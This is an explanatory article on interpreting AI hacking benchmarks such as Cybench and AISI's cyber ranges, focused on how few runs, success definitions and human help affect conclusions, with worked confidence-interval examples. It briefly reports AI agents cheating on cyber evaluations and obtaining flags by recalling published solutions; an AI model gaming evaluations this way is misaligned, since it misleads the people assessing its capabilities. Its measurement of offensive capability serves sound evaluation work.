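# How to Read AI Hacking Benchmarks: Few Runs, Near Misses and Human Steering

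## What a hacking benchmark records and what people conclude from it

A hacking benchmark tests how well an AI agent can attack a fixed set of computer targets with known weaknesses. An agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) connected to software that lets it run commands on a computer and read the output. Policymakers, AI developers and researchers use the results to estimate how much a model could help criminals and how much penetration testing it could take over. In penetration testing, organisations authorise attacks on their own systems to find weaknesses.

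A hacking benchmark produces a log of each attempt and a verdict, usually just success or failure. People draw much broader conclusions from these verdicts. Whether those conclusions hold depends on how many attempts there were, what counted as success, and whether a person helped the AI.

### One run from start to finish

A challenge is one test target with a fixed goal, and a run is one agent's attempt at a challenge, from a fresh start to its end. For example, in Cybench, a widely used benchmark from Stanford University (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, *Cybench*, 2024), the agent receives a short text that states the goal, names the target and lists the files it may read. In one challenge the target is a website with a login page, and the agent gets a copy of the site's source code. The goal is to recover a flag, a secret string that only a successful attack should reveal.

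The agent then works in a loop. The model writes a response containing a command, the benchmark software runs the command on an isolated Linux machine, and the output goes into the agent's memory for the next response. In the original Cybench set-up, that memory held only the initial instructions and the last three exchanges. The run ended when the agent submitted an answer or after 15 rounds. The software then compared the answer with the correct flag and recorded 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

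Not all runs end cleanly. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against one deliberately weak server with three services. A small model, qwen2.5-coder, declared the attack finished too early in 52 runs, and GPT-4o-mini used up its 25 rounds in 23 runs. Another 39 runs, all with Claude Sonnet 4, broke off because the servers of its developer, Anthropic, were overloaded. Those 39 runs don't measure the model's skill, and a later section deals with such invalid runs.

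The result of every run depends on the scaffold as well as the model. The scaffold is the software that supplies the model's tools, its memory and any automatic prompts. Erdem's scaffold prompted the model to move on when it repeated itself or stayed too long in one phase of the attack, and he says explicitly that these prompts are properties of the test harness.

The other is the budget, the limit on what one run may consume. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, stopped each run at $3 of model fees and counted anything beyond that as a failure. Other evaluators limit steps, hours or tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A recorded failure means that the agent did not succeed within the budget, but papers do not always state what the budget was. Happe and Cito (2025) surveyed the field up to May 2025 in *Benchmarking Practices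 in LLM-driven Offensive Security* and found that only half of the papers stated how long a run could last. The stated limits ranged from 15 to 60 steps, or from 10 minutes to 48 hours.

### Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges

Capture-the-flag competitions, or CTFs, are contests in which human teams race to recover flags from prepared targets. They make convenient benchmark material, since a program can check the answer and the contest leaves a record of how long people needed. Zhang and colleagues took 40 challenges from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024, covering cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous group. Their measure of difficulty is the time that the fastest human team took, which runs from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. They gave eight models a single attempt at each challenge. The best of them, Claude 3.5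 Sonnet, solved 7 of the 40, and without guidance no model solved anything that had taken people more than 11 minutes. (Cybench also has a mode that splits a challenge into guiding questions, which matters for partial scoring.)

Those scores are now out of date. *CT0* (2026), which presents a small model specialised in security, reports that the strongest models now solve more than 80% of 33 Cybench challenges, counting a challenge as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses 39 of the challenges, runs each three times and averages the results. So "a Cybench score" may refer to 40, 39 or 33 challenges, and to a single attempt, an average of three or the best of three. Scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

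A CTF challenge mostly tests one skill on one target. A cyber range is a simulated network where an attack takes many steps, typically across several machines, and the agent has to use what it finds on one machine to reach the next. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, built a range called The Last Ones that imitates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs, and that it averaged 22 steps.

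*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers a larger, public set of eight ranges with 156 internal machines, 113 of which are decoys. Agents get up to 500 steps and two hours per range and may stop earlier. The benchmark also tests attacks on 15 real web applications, with 150 steps each.

Ranges resemble a real intrusion more closely than CTF challenges do, but they yield fewer separate results. An agent that attempts forty CTF challenges is tested on forty different problems, while ten runs of The Last Ones test it on the same network each time.

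### Why identical runs end differently

Repeating a run with the same model, scaffold, budget and target may change the verdict, partly because language models generate text with some randomness. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws unlikely tokens. At temperature zero the software should always pick the most likely token, but runs can still differ because the computers that serve the model round numbers slightly differently depending on their hardware and how they group requests.

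*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traced how such small differences grow. Its 60,000 runs were on software repair, not hacking, but the loop of commands and outputs is the same. For one of the agents, two runs of the same task typically differed from the fifth token on at the normal temperature, and from the 56th at temperature zero. Everything the model writes depends on the text so far, so the difference carries forward. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens matched exactly. Then one run looked for a piece of code in a single file and ended up making its repair in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

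The target and the tools also add variation. A scan may finish just within a time limit in one run and just miss it in another. Real exploits often work only some of the time, as Happe and Cito point out, and a failed one can crash the target, which rules out that line of attack for the rest of the run. If the evaluator does not restore the target, the damage may carry over to the next run. Liu and colleagues reset the target between runs, while Erdem set up a fresh server for each batch.

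Hacking agents take different paths from one run to the next. In one run on a range built by Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable service with a ready-made tool and failed. In another run, it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine. Erdem counted 98 distinct strategies in 100 runs of GPT-4o-mini, 56 of which compromised all three services.

A single run is unreliable when a model's own success rate is far from both 0 and 100%. In Erdem's study, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 56% of its runs, so the outcome of any one run was almost as hard to predict as a coin toss. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) also cites the study as a sign that single runs are unreliable, but its reason is that success rates ranged from 25% to 85% across the four models. A spread between models would appear even if every model behaved the same way each time.

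### Four conclusions, four kinds of evidence

The most modest conclusion is that the agent can complete the challenge at all. One success is enough to support it, provided that no person supplied the decisive step and that the flag came from the attack. An agent can also get the flag by recalling a published solution or stumbling on a flag that the challenge leaves exposed, as Milner and colleagues document. Mythos Preview's three complete runs were enough to show that it can complete The Last Ones. AISI inferred from them that the model can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has access to the network. It declined to say the same of well-defended systems, because its range had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

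Failures carry less weight here. In April, Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the version had changed, the earlier failures may not have been bad luck, but they did not show a lasting limit of the model.

An agent is reliable at a challenge if its success rate per run (p) is high. This rate is the probability that a run with a given model, scaffold and budget solves the challenge. One success shows only that p is above zero. Estimating p takes repeated runs on the same challenge, and with only a few runs, the confidence interval (the range of rates compatible with the results) is wide. How high p must be depends on the use. A rate of 10% may be enough for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but an attacker whose first failure alerts the defenders may not get another try.

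Much of the public argument is about which model is better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. But on *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, Mythos Preview solved 157 instances and GPT-5.5 solved 120, with a limit of two hours per instance. Each model ran in its own developer's scaffold, so the benchmark compared two combinations of model and scaffold.

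A ranking needs enough runs of both agents, under equal conditions, for the gap to exceed what chance would produce. Small gaps rarely persist when the agents are run again. In the original Cybench results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7 challenges and GPT-4o solved 5 on a single attempt. When Zhang and colleagues allowed three attempts and kept the best, both solved 7. In the cyber ranges of Liu and colleagues, Qwen-3.7-Max came second on a single run and Claude Opus 4.7 shared fourth place, but Opus came second on the average of three runs. Twelve Opus runs ended in refusals and were excluded from its average, which may account for some of the change. More runs also don't correct for unequal conditions. Erdem had 100 runs per model, but Claude ran at a temperature of 1.0 and the others at 0.3 because of an oversight he discovered afterwards.

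The most important conclusion for policy is that a person with this model could carry out the attack. Autonomous runs do not measure this, and they can understate or overstate what a person could do. A person may get the agent past an obstacle that would have ended its run. According to *PentestChain* (2026), agents on AutoPenBench, a benchmark of 33 penetration-testing tasks, succeed far less often alone than with human help. But a run can also depend on expert setup. AISI's staff pointed Mythos Preview at its target and gave it network access, and a novice might not manage either.

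Results with human help do not settle the question either. *APT-Agent* (2026) reports success in 59 of 70 runs, but it counted a run as a failure only if it needed more than three human interventions, so the figure reflects the work of both the agent and its operators. Testing the claim requires measuring uplift, which is how much better people do with the AI than comparable people do without it.

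### How many runs stand behind published results

Happe and Cito's survey is the best record of common practice until recently. They started from existing surveys of offensive security with language models, followed the references, and kept English-language papers from 2023 to May 2025 that presented an attacking agent and tested it on a documented set of targets. This left 19 papers, which covered 18 agents.

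Their text gives a range of 1 to 6 runs per model, with an average of 4.6 and a median of 5, but their table includes an agent with 10. The table has figures for 14 of the 18 agents: two with one run, two with three, eight with five, one with six and one with ten. The average is 4.6 only if the ten is included, so the range should be 1 to 10. The other four entries are blank. One of them is Cybench, whose paper does state its number of attempts, so a blank does not prove that a paper left the number out.

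Five runs per model was normal, then, and practice in 2026 is mixed.

| Work | Target | Runs per model and challenge |
|---|---|---|
| *CT0* | 171 subtasks from Cybench | 1 |
| Milner and colleagues | 240 CTF challenges | about 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | 15 web applications, 8 cyber ranges | 3 |
| *Beyond Success Rate* | 39 Cybench challenges | 3 |
| AISI, newest models | its own CTF challenges | 5 |
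| AISI, Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 10 |
| *APT-Agent* | 7 network services | 10 |
| Erdem | 1 server with 3 services | 100 |

(The figure for Milner and colleagues follows from their totals: 1,435 runs for six models on 240 challenges.)

Cost explains much of this. A single run of The Last Ones may use 100 million tokens. To save money on some older models, AISI did 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to the full budget. Evaluators on a fixed budget have to choose between more challenges and more runs of each, and most choose more challenges. Erdem chose more runs, so his success rates are far more precise than anything else in the table, but they come from one deliberately weak server.

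## What one or two runs show about a single challenge

Suppose an agent attempts a challenge once and fails, so the log records a 0. The meaning of that 0 depends on the agent's success rate per run, p, which evaluators cannot observe and have to infer. We can model each run as drawing one ball from an urn, where a share p of the balls stands for success, and then putting it back, so p stays the same and no result affects the next. Real runs sometimes break these assumptions, usually in ways that make a few runs even less informative.

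### Intervals for a handful of runs

A 95% confidence interval contains every value of p that is reasonably consistent with the results. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval excludes a value of p as too high if, at that value, the chance of doing as badly as observed or worse would be below 2.5%. It excludes a value as too low if the chance of doing as well as observed or better would be below 2.5%.

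If the success rate is p, a run fails with probability 1 − p, which is at least 2.5% as long as p is no higher than 97.5%. By that 2.5% cutoff, a single failure is compatible with every success rate from 0 to 97.5%.

If p is the chance of success in each run, two failures in a row have probability (1 − p)². This equals 2.5% when p is about 84%, so 84% is the upper limit for p. After n failures in n runs, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). Ten failures lower it to 31%, which is still a high success rate for an attack that someone can repeat.

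One success and one failure in two runs rule out only success rates below about 1.3% or above about 98.7%. The probability of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)², falls to 2.5% when the success rate p drops to 1.3%. The probability of at most one success, 1 − p², falls to 2.5% when p rises to 98.7%.

| Result | Exact 95% interval for p |
|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 0% to 97.5% |
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
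| 0 of 2 | 0% to 84% |
| 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% |
| 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |

The method used to calculate the interval matters most when runs are few. Erdem uses Wilson intervals, a common approximation. For 85 successes in 100 runs, Wilson gives 77% to 91% and the exact method gives 76% to 91%. For a single failed run, the upper limit is 79% with Wilson and 97.5% with the exact method. The exact interval tends to be wider than necessary because it is designed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time over many experiments, whatever that rate is.

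Perfect scores need the same caution as zeros. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on every run of the six longest tasks in AISI's suite of short, self-contained challenges. Each of these tasks takes human experts eight hours or more. AISI normally gives recent models five runs per task. If it did so here, a perfect score on any one task is compatible with a success rate as low as 48%. Together, the six perfect scores are much stronger evidence about the group than any one score is about its own task.

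### Why one success outweighs one failure

If an agent cannot solve a challenge, then p = 0 and no run will ever succeed. One success therefore shows that the agent can solve it, however many other runs fail. For example, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed AISI's range The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. That one success shows that Kimi K3 can complete the range under the test conditions, despite the nine failures.

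A correct answer alone doesn't show that a model can solve a challenge, though, because the model may have cheated. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

A failure is much weaker evidence than a success, because capable agents fail too. An agent that can never solve the challenge (p = 0) is certain to fail, but one that solves it in 10% of runs (p = 0.1) still fails 90% of the time. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the run should put the odds at 53 to 47 in favour of p = 0 after one failure. Ten failures in ten runs would only move the odds to about 74 to 26.

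A series of failures sets an upper limit on p only for the token budget tested. AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance on The Last Ones was still improving at 100 million tokens per run, so the same model may have a higher p with more tokens.

A reader needs to know how many times a model failed to put an upper limit on its success rate. AISI's April post reports that Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower but doesn't give the number of attempts. Two failures would be consistent with a success rate as high as 84%, and ten with a rate as high as 31%.

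### The chance of missing an ability

The same arithmetic shows how often an evaluator will miss something an agent can do. If the agent succeeds with probability p in each run, then all n runs fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.3, an evaluator will miss the ability 70% of the time with one run per challenge and 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time with two.

The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up. This comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for n.

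| Success rate p | All of 1 run fails | All of 2 fail | All of 5 fail | All of 10 fail | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 17% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

For small p, the last column is close to 3/p. The median in Happe and Cito's survey of the field is five runs per model. That is enough to detect an ability that works half the time, but if an ability works only a tenth of the time, there is a 59% chance that all five runs will fail.

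(The 29 runs for p = 0.1 do not quite match the exact interval. After 29 failures in 29 runs, the interval still reaches up to 12%, because it tolerates an error of only 2.5% at the upper end, while the table uses 5%.)

Rare successes are also the easiest to miss when an evaluator limits runs to save money. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that ends an evaluation early once the estimates are precise or stable enough. AISI warns that stopping early is most dangerous when a model seldom succeeds, because one rare success "can be the whole point of the test". The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. Some model and task pairs need only a handful of runs for a precise estimate and others need many more, which is an argument against giving every challenge the same number of runs.

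On The Last Ones, fewer runs could have hidden the models' successes. If AISI had made only two of its ten original attempts with Mythos Preview, picked at random, there would have been a 47% chance that both failed. A random five of Kimi K3's ten attempts would have missed its only success half the time. Five is a realistic number for this range, since *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that reuses AISI's earlier data, describes five independent runs of up to 100 million tokens.

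### A study with 100 runs per model

Erdem's May 2026 preprint measures p far more precisely than five or ten runs can. Over 60 hours in March 2026, he ran Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and qwen2.5-coder:14b 100 times each against the same kind of server. The server had a web shop with a database flaw, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone in. All four models got the same instructions, which described the work as an authorised test, named suitable tools and listed the phases of the attack in order.

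Full success meant compromising all three services in one run. A script decided this by applying fixed rules to the logs. The exact intervals were calculated from the counts.

| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Exact 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 76% to 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 51% to 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 46% to 66% |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 17% to 35% |

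Claude's success count understates its ability because server failures cut short its other 39 runs. qwen2.5-coder compromised the whole server in a quarter of its runs, and at that rate two runs would both fail 56% of the time. Even with 100 runs, the confidence interval for a model that succeeds about half the time is about 20 percentage points wide.

The deliberately weak target, the automatic prompts and the choice of models all limit what the study can show. Erdem calls the three cloud models frontier models, but they were small or old by the standards of spring 2026. Stronger models might succeed almost every time on this server, in which case one run would usually predict the next. Erdem is also the only author and works independently, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

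We can therefore infer little from his success rates about current models or other targets. His finding that identical runs vary more plausibly applies elsewhere, since far stronger models also have mixed results on harder targets such as The Last Ones.

### Comparing two models on one challenge

The study's fairest comparison is between Gemini and GPT-4o-mini. Both ran at a temperature of 0.3, kept the same amount of conversation history and attacked the same server, and neither had server failures. Gemini succeeded in 85 of its 100 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56 of its 100, a gap far too large to plausibly be due to chance.

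Suppose these two counts are the true success rates, and an evaluator gives each model one run. The probability that Gemini succeeds and GPT-4o-mini fails is 0.85 × 0.44 = 37%, and the probability of the reverse is 0.15 × 0.56 = 8%. The most likely result, at 54%, is a tie, usually because both models succeed, even though their success rates are 29 points apart.

With two runs per model, the evaluator compares how many succeeded. Gemini has more successes 55% of the time, the models tie 36% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini has more 10% of the time. Reversals are slightly more frequent than with one run because the second run breaks some ties in the wrong direction.

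| Runs per model | Gemini ahead | Tie | GPT-4o-mini ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 54% | 8% |
| 2 | 55% | 36% | 10% |
| 10 | 89% | 7% | 4% |

(The rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

Ten runs per model usually put the two models in the right order, but seldom provide convincing evidence of a difference. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, takes the total number of successes as given and calculates the probability that chance alone would divide them between the models at least as unevenly as in the experiment. Researchers conventionally treat a probability below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. This probability is called a p-value and is distinct from the success rate p. If the true success rates were 85% and 56%, ten runs per model would produce a p-value below 0.05 only about 13% of the time.

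Erdem recommends at least 30 runs per model and target. He calculates that 30 runs would detect a gap such as that between 75% and 35% about 80% of the time. The gap between Gemini and GPT-4o-mini is smaller, and detecting it equally often with Fisher's test would take about 45 runs of each model.

More runs make the comparison more precise, but only for the chosen definition of success. GPT-4o-mini listed the contents of the file server in 98 runs and Gemini in 85, so counting that as success would reverse their order. GPT-4o-mini also ran out of rounds in 23 of its unsuccessful runs, compared with 7 for Gemini, so a higher limit might have narrowed the gap in successful runs.

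### Completion counts on The Last Ones

Published comparisons on AISI's range use about ten runs per model. Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, and in May AISI reported 6 of 10 for a later version of the same model. The completion rate appears to have doubled in a month.

The intervals are 7% to 65% for the first count and 26% to 88% for the second, so they overlap widely. Overlap alone does not rule out a real difference, but Fisher's test also gives little evidence of one. If the checkpoint made no difference, chance would still split the 9 successes in 20 runs at least as unevenly as 3 to 6 about 37% of the time.

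A p-value of 0.37 does not show that the two checkpoints are equally good either. If their true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten runs of each would usually be too few to detect the difference. Detecting it 80% of the time would take almost 50 runs per checkpoint. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for two of Anthropic's Opus models. At that price, 100 runs would cost about $8,500 in model fees. Mythos Preview may cost more, and each run also takes time and computing equipment, but a government institute could still make a firmer comparison.

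The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower 3 times and its predecessor never did, which also suggests an improvement. However, even 0 of 10 runs against 3 of 10 would give a p-value of 0.21. The improvement is plausible, but the completion counts do not show how large it is.

The same calculation applies to Mythos Preview being the first model on record to complete The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 also had ten runs with the full budget and completed none, but a model with a true completion rate of 10% would fail all ten runs 35% of the time. The number of steps each model completed is a better measure of the gap between them than the completion counts.

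| Model | Completed runs | Exact 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

GPT-5.5 appears twice because its count changed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives 2 of 10 from AISI's first evaluation, while AISI's May post gives 3 of 10 without explaining the difference. Chance could easily produce one more success in ten runs, so the higher count doesn't suggest that GPT-5.5 improved. Counts of 2 and 3 out of 10 fit the headline's claim that the two models match, but they would also be unsurprising if one model succeeded 10% of the time and the other 50%. The headline also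 draws on results from AISI's shorter tasks, where this uncertainty is smaller.

Among the models in the table that succeeded, the evidence for a real difference is strongest between the highest and lowest scorers. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models, both at developing exploits and on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs and the newer Mythos checkpoint in 6 of 10, which gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Comparing Kimi K3 with the earlier checkpoint, which completed 3 of 10, gives a p-value of 0.58. The assessment's conclusion is reasonable, but supporting it requires the exploit results and the progress within runs as well as the completion counts.

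AISI itself treats comparisons on its ranges as weaker evidence than those on its shorter tasks, because it has far fewer ranges.

### When runs are not independent

All these calculations assume that runs are independent draws with the same success rate, p. Conditions can vary between runs without breaking this assumption. If each run independently has some chance of getting a fast or slow server, the calculations still hold, and p is the average success rate. The assumption fails when several runs share the same good or bad conditions.

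Suppose a tool that an agent needs is down on half of all days. The agent succeeds in 60% of runs when the tool works and in none when it is down, so its average success rate is 30%. Ten runs would all fail about 3% of the time if each were on a different, randomly chosen day, but about half the time if they were all on the same day. An evaluator who does ten runs on one bad day therefore learns hardly more about the average than from a single run.

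Something similar happened in Erdem's study, where Claude broke into the web shop's database in 84% of its first 50 runs but only 54% of its last 50. Chance would rarely produce such a difference (p-value 0.002). He attributes the decline to Anthropic's servers being overloaded. An evaluator who made only five runs would have got a different impression depending on the hour. The interval for Claude's 61 successes is therefore too narrow to describe how the model performs in general. The other three models showed no such trend.

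Earlier runs can also affect later ones through the data they leave behind. One of the tools in the study stored its findings about the database on disk, and Erdem did not clear them between runs. Only the first run on each of his two servers started without stored findings, so GPT-4o-mini could use what Gemini's runs had found. He estimates that this saved 5 to 30 seconds per run and did not affect the number of rounds. On a harder target, stored findings could let later runs skip a step that the first run had to work out, so ten successes might depend heavily on what the first run found.

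A change of model during testing breaks the assumption that p stays the same. Combining Mythos Preview's 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 gives 9 of 20 and a narrower interval, but the result describes a mixture of two checkpoints. Developers can also update a model without changing its name or telling users, so runs from different months may come from different versions.

The exact interval also assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance. Someone who keeps running the agent until it succeeds, and then reports one success in that many runs, will overstate the success rate on average. If the true rate is 10%, the reported rates average about 26%, because a success on the first run counts as 100% and one on the second counts as 50%. Such a series still proves that the agent can solve the challenge. To estimate how often it does, the evaluator has to account for the stopping rule or do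 a new set of runs with the number fixed in advance.

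## From single challenges to a benchmark score

One run is weak evidence of whether an AI can solve a particular challenge, but a benchmark contains dozens of challenges, and good and bad luck partly cancel out across them. This is the best argument for running each challenge only once. An evaluator limited to 80 runs may learn more from running 80 challenges once than from running 40 challenges twice. That depends on what the evaluator wants to know, because a benchmark score has two sources of error and repeated runs reduce only one of them.

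### Run noise and the choice of challenges

Much of the current guidance goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Miller at Anthropic. The paper treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. A score can then be wrong because the agent was lucky or unlucky in its runs (run noise), or because the sample is easier or harder than the pool (the choice of challenges). Running the same challenges again reduces run noise but gives no information about challenges outside the benchmark.

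Suppose a benchmark has 40 challenges. An agent's success rate per run, p, is 0.9 on ten of them, 0.5 on another ten and 0.1 on the remaining twenty. Its average success rate is 40%, so it solves 16 challenges on average if it attempts each one once.

The standard error is roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the true average. Its square, the variance, is easier to calculate with because the variances of independent errors add. A single run has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.9 or 0.1 and 0.25 when p is 0.5. The average over the 40 challenges is 0.13. The variance of the average of 40 results is therefore 0.13/40, and the standard error is the square root of that, 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points.

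The error from the choice of challenges depends on how much p varies between them. The squared distances from the average of 0.4 are 0.25, 0.01 and 0.09 for the three groups, and their weighted average is 0.11. With 40 challenges, this error is the square root of 0.11/40, or 5.2 points. For n challenges with K runs each, the variance of the score is therefore (0.11 + 0.13/K)/n.

| Runs per challenge | Error from run noise | Error from the choice of challenges | Total standard error |
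|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 points | 5.2 points | 7.7 points |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 5.5 |

Ten runs per challenge cost ten times as much as one, but they reduce the total error by less than a third.

### More challenges or more runs

Adding challenges reduces both errors. Running 80 challenges of the same mix once each gives a standard error of 5.5 points, the same as running 40 challenges ten times each, but takes a fifth as many runs. If the total number of runs is fixed, a single run per challenge always gives the most precise estimate of the average over the pool. Miller works through a similar case in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third and six answers cut it by five ninths, but more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions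 cuts it by half.

The argument assumes that evaluators can get more challenges of the same kind, which they often can't. Cybench has 40 challenges, and AISI has reported results on only two cyber ranges. Once a model has attempted every available challenge, evaluators can make the score more precise only by repeating them.

It also assumes that the evaluator cares about the wider pool. Sometimes the evaluator cares only about the benchmark itself, for example when an institute wants to know whether a new model does better than the last one on the same test suite. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that only run noise matters in such cases. The relevant error in the example is then 5.7 points with one run and 1.8 with ten. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) estimates how often a subset of tasks leads to the same conclusion as the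 full benchmark, and explicitly makes no claim about future tasks.

Luck also cancels out only if runs are independent. More challenges would not help if all the runs shared the same overloaded servers.

A model may suit one benchmark or one scaffold unusually well, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) proves that adding more tasks from the same benchmark, however many, cannot remove the resulting error. Spreading the same number of tasks over several benchmarks can reduce it, if the benchmarks are similarly informative and cost nothing extra to set up. For hacking agents, setting up another benchmark may well be the larger expense.

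Evaluators can also repeat only some challenges, since run noise differs between tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran 432 configurations five times each and found that the consistency of outcomes was 0.86 overall but 0.73 on the least reliable task. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, ran the 23 least reliable of its 42 tasks four times each and the other 19 once. Its overall score varied less with these 111 runs than with three runs of every task, which would have taken 126. Repeating only some challenges is not always worth the effort. In the 40-challenge example, the best division of 80 runs lowers run noise only from 4.0 to 3.9 points, and the evaluator would need earlier runs to know which challenges to repeat.

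Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove run noise, even though it would take fewer runs. Suppose a model gets some true/false questions right 60% of the time and others 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it would always get the first group right and the second group wrong. The run noise would be gone, but scores would vary more between questions, and repeating the runs can't reduce that variation. The setting can also change the average score. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one software-repair agent's score fell from 31.4% at its normal temperature to 20.4% at zero.

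### What one run per challenge can support

If the agent in the example attempts all 40 challenges once, its score on that set will fall between about 29% and 51% in 95% of such tests. As an estimate for the wider pool, the score has a margin of about 15 points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish an agent that solves 40% of such challenges from one that solves hardly any or nearly all of them.

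The estimate improves on larger benchmarks, but less than people might hope. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on 500 tasks. The standard deviation between complete passes was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the gap between an agent's best and worst pass was 2.2 to 6.0 points. They conclude that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. With 40 tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would be about 2.5 to 6.4 points, similar to the run noise in the example.

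A fairly reliable average does not make the results on individual challenges any more reliable. The agent will solve about two of its twenty hardest challenges in a single pass, but a second pass will probably solve a different two. This is a problem for headlines that call a model the first to solve a challenge. Suppose two developers test agents with identical success rates on every challenge, one after the other. There is an 85% chance that the second agent solves at least one of the twenty hard challenges that the first one failed. The second agent did solve that challenge, but calling it the first to do so suggests progress, even though the two agents are equally good. To support the headline, the evaluator would have to run the earlier agent on that challenge many more times.

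### Comparing models on the same challenges

If two agents attempt the same challenges, an evaluator can make a paired comparison by subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each challenge and calculating the standard error from these differences. A hard challenge lowers both scores, so much of the error from the choice of challenges cancels out.

Suppose a second agent also succeeds in 90% of its runs on the ten easy challenges, but in 70% of those on the ten middle ones and 20% of those on the twenty hard ones. Its average is 50%, 10 points higher than the first agent's. The table gives the standard error of the measured gap.

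| Runs per challenge | Each agent gets its own random set of 40 | Both agents get the same 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 points | 8.5 points |
| 2 | 9.3 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 2.9 |

With one run per challenge, pairing helps only a little, because most of the remaining error comes from random variation between runs. If two agents were 10 points apart, an evaluator would find a statistically significant difference about a fifth of the time, and the weaker agent would score higher in about 9% of tests. With ten runs on each of the same challenges, the evaluator would detect the gap more than 90% of the time.

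Wang finds the same pattern in real results from many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, run noise is typically larger than the error from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two typical models must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per question. Pairing the comparison or averaging many answers per question lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

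For estimating one agent's average, 400 runs on 400 challenges are far better than ten runs on each of 40. But for the gap between the two agents in the example, the standard error is 2.7 points with 400 challenges and 2.9 with 40. An evaluator who mainly wants to rank models therefore loses very little precision by repeating challenges, and also gets a usable success rate for each one.

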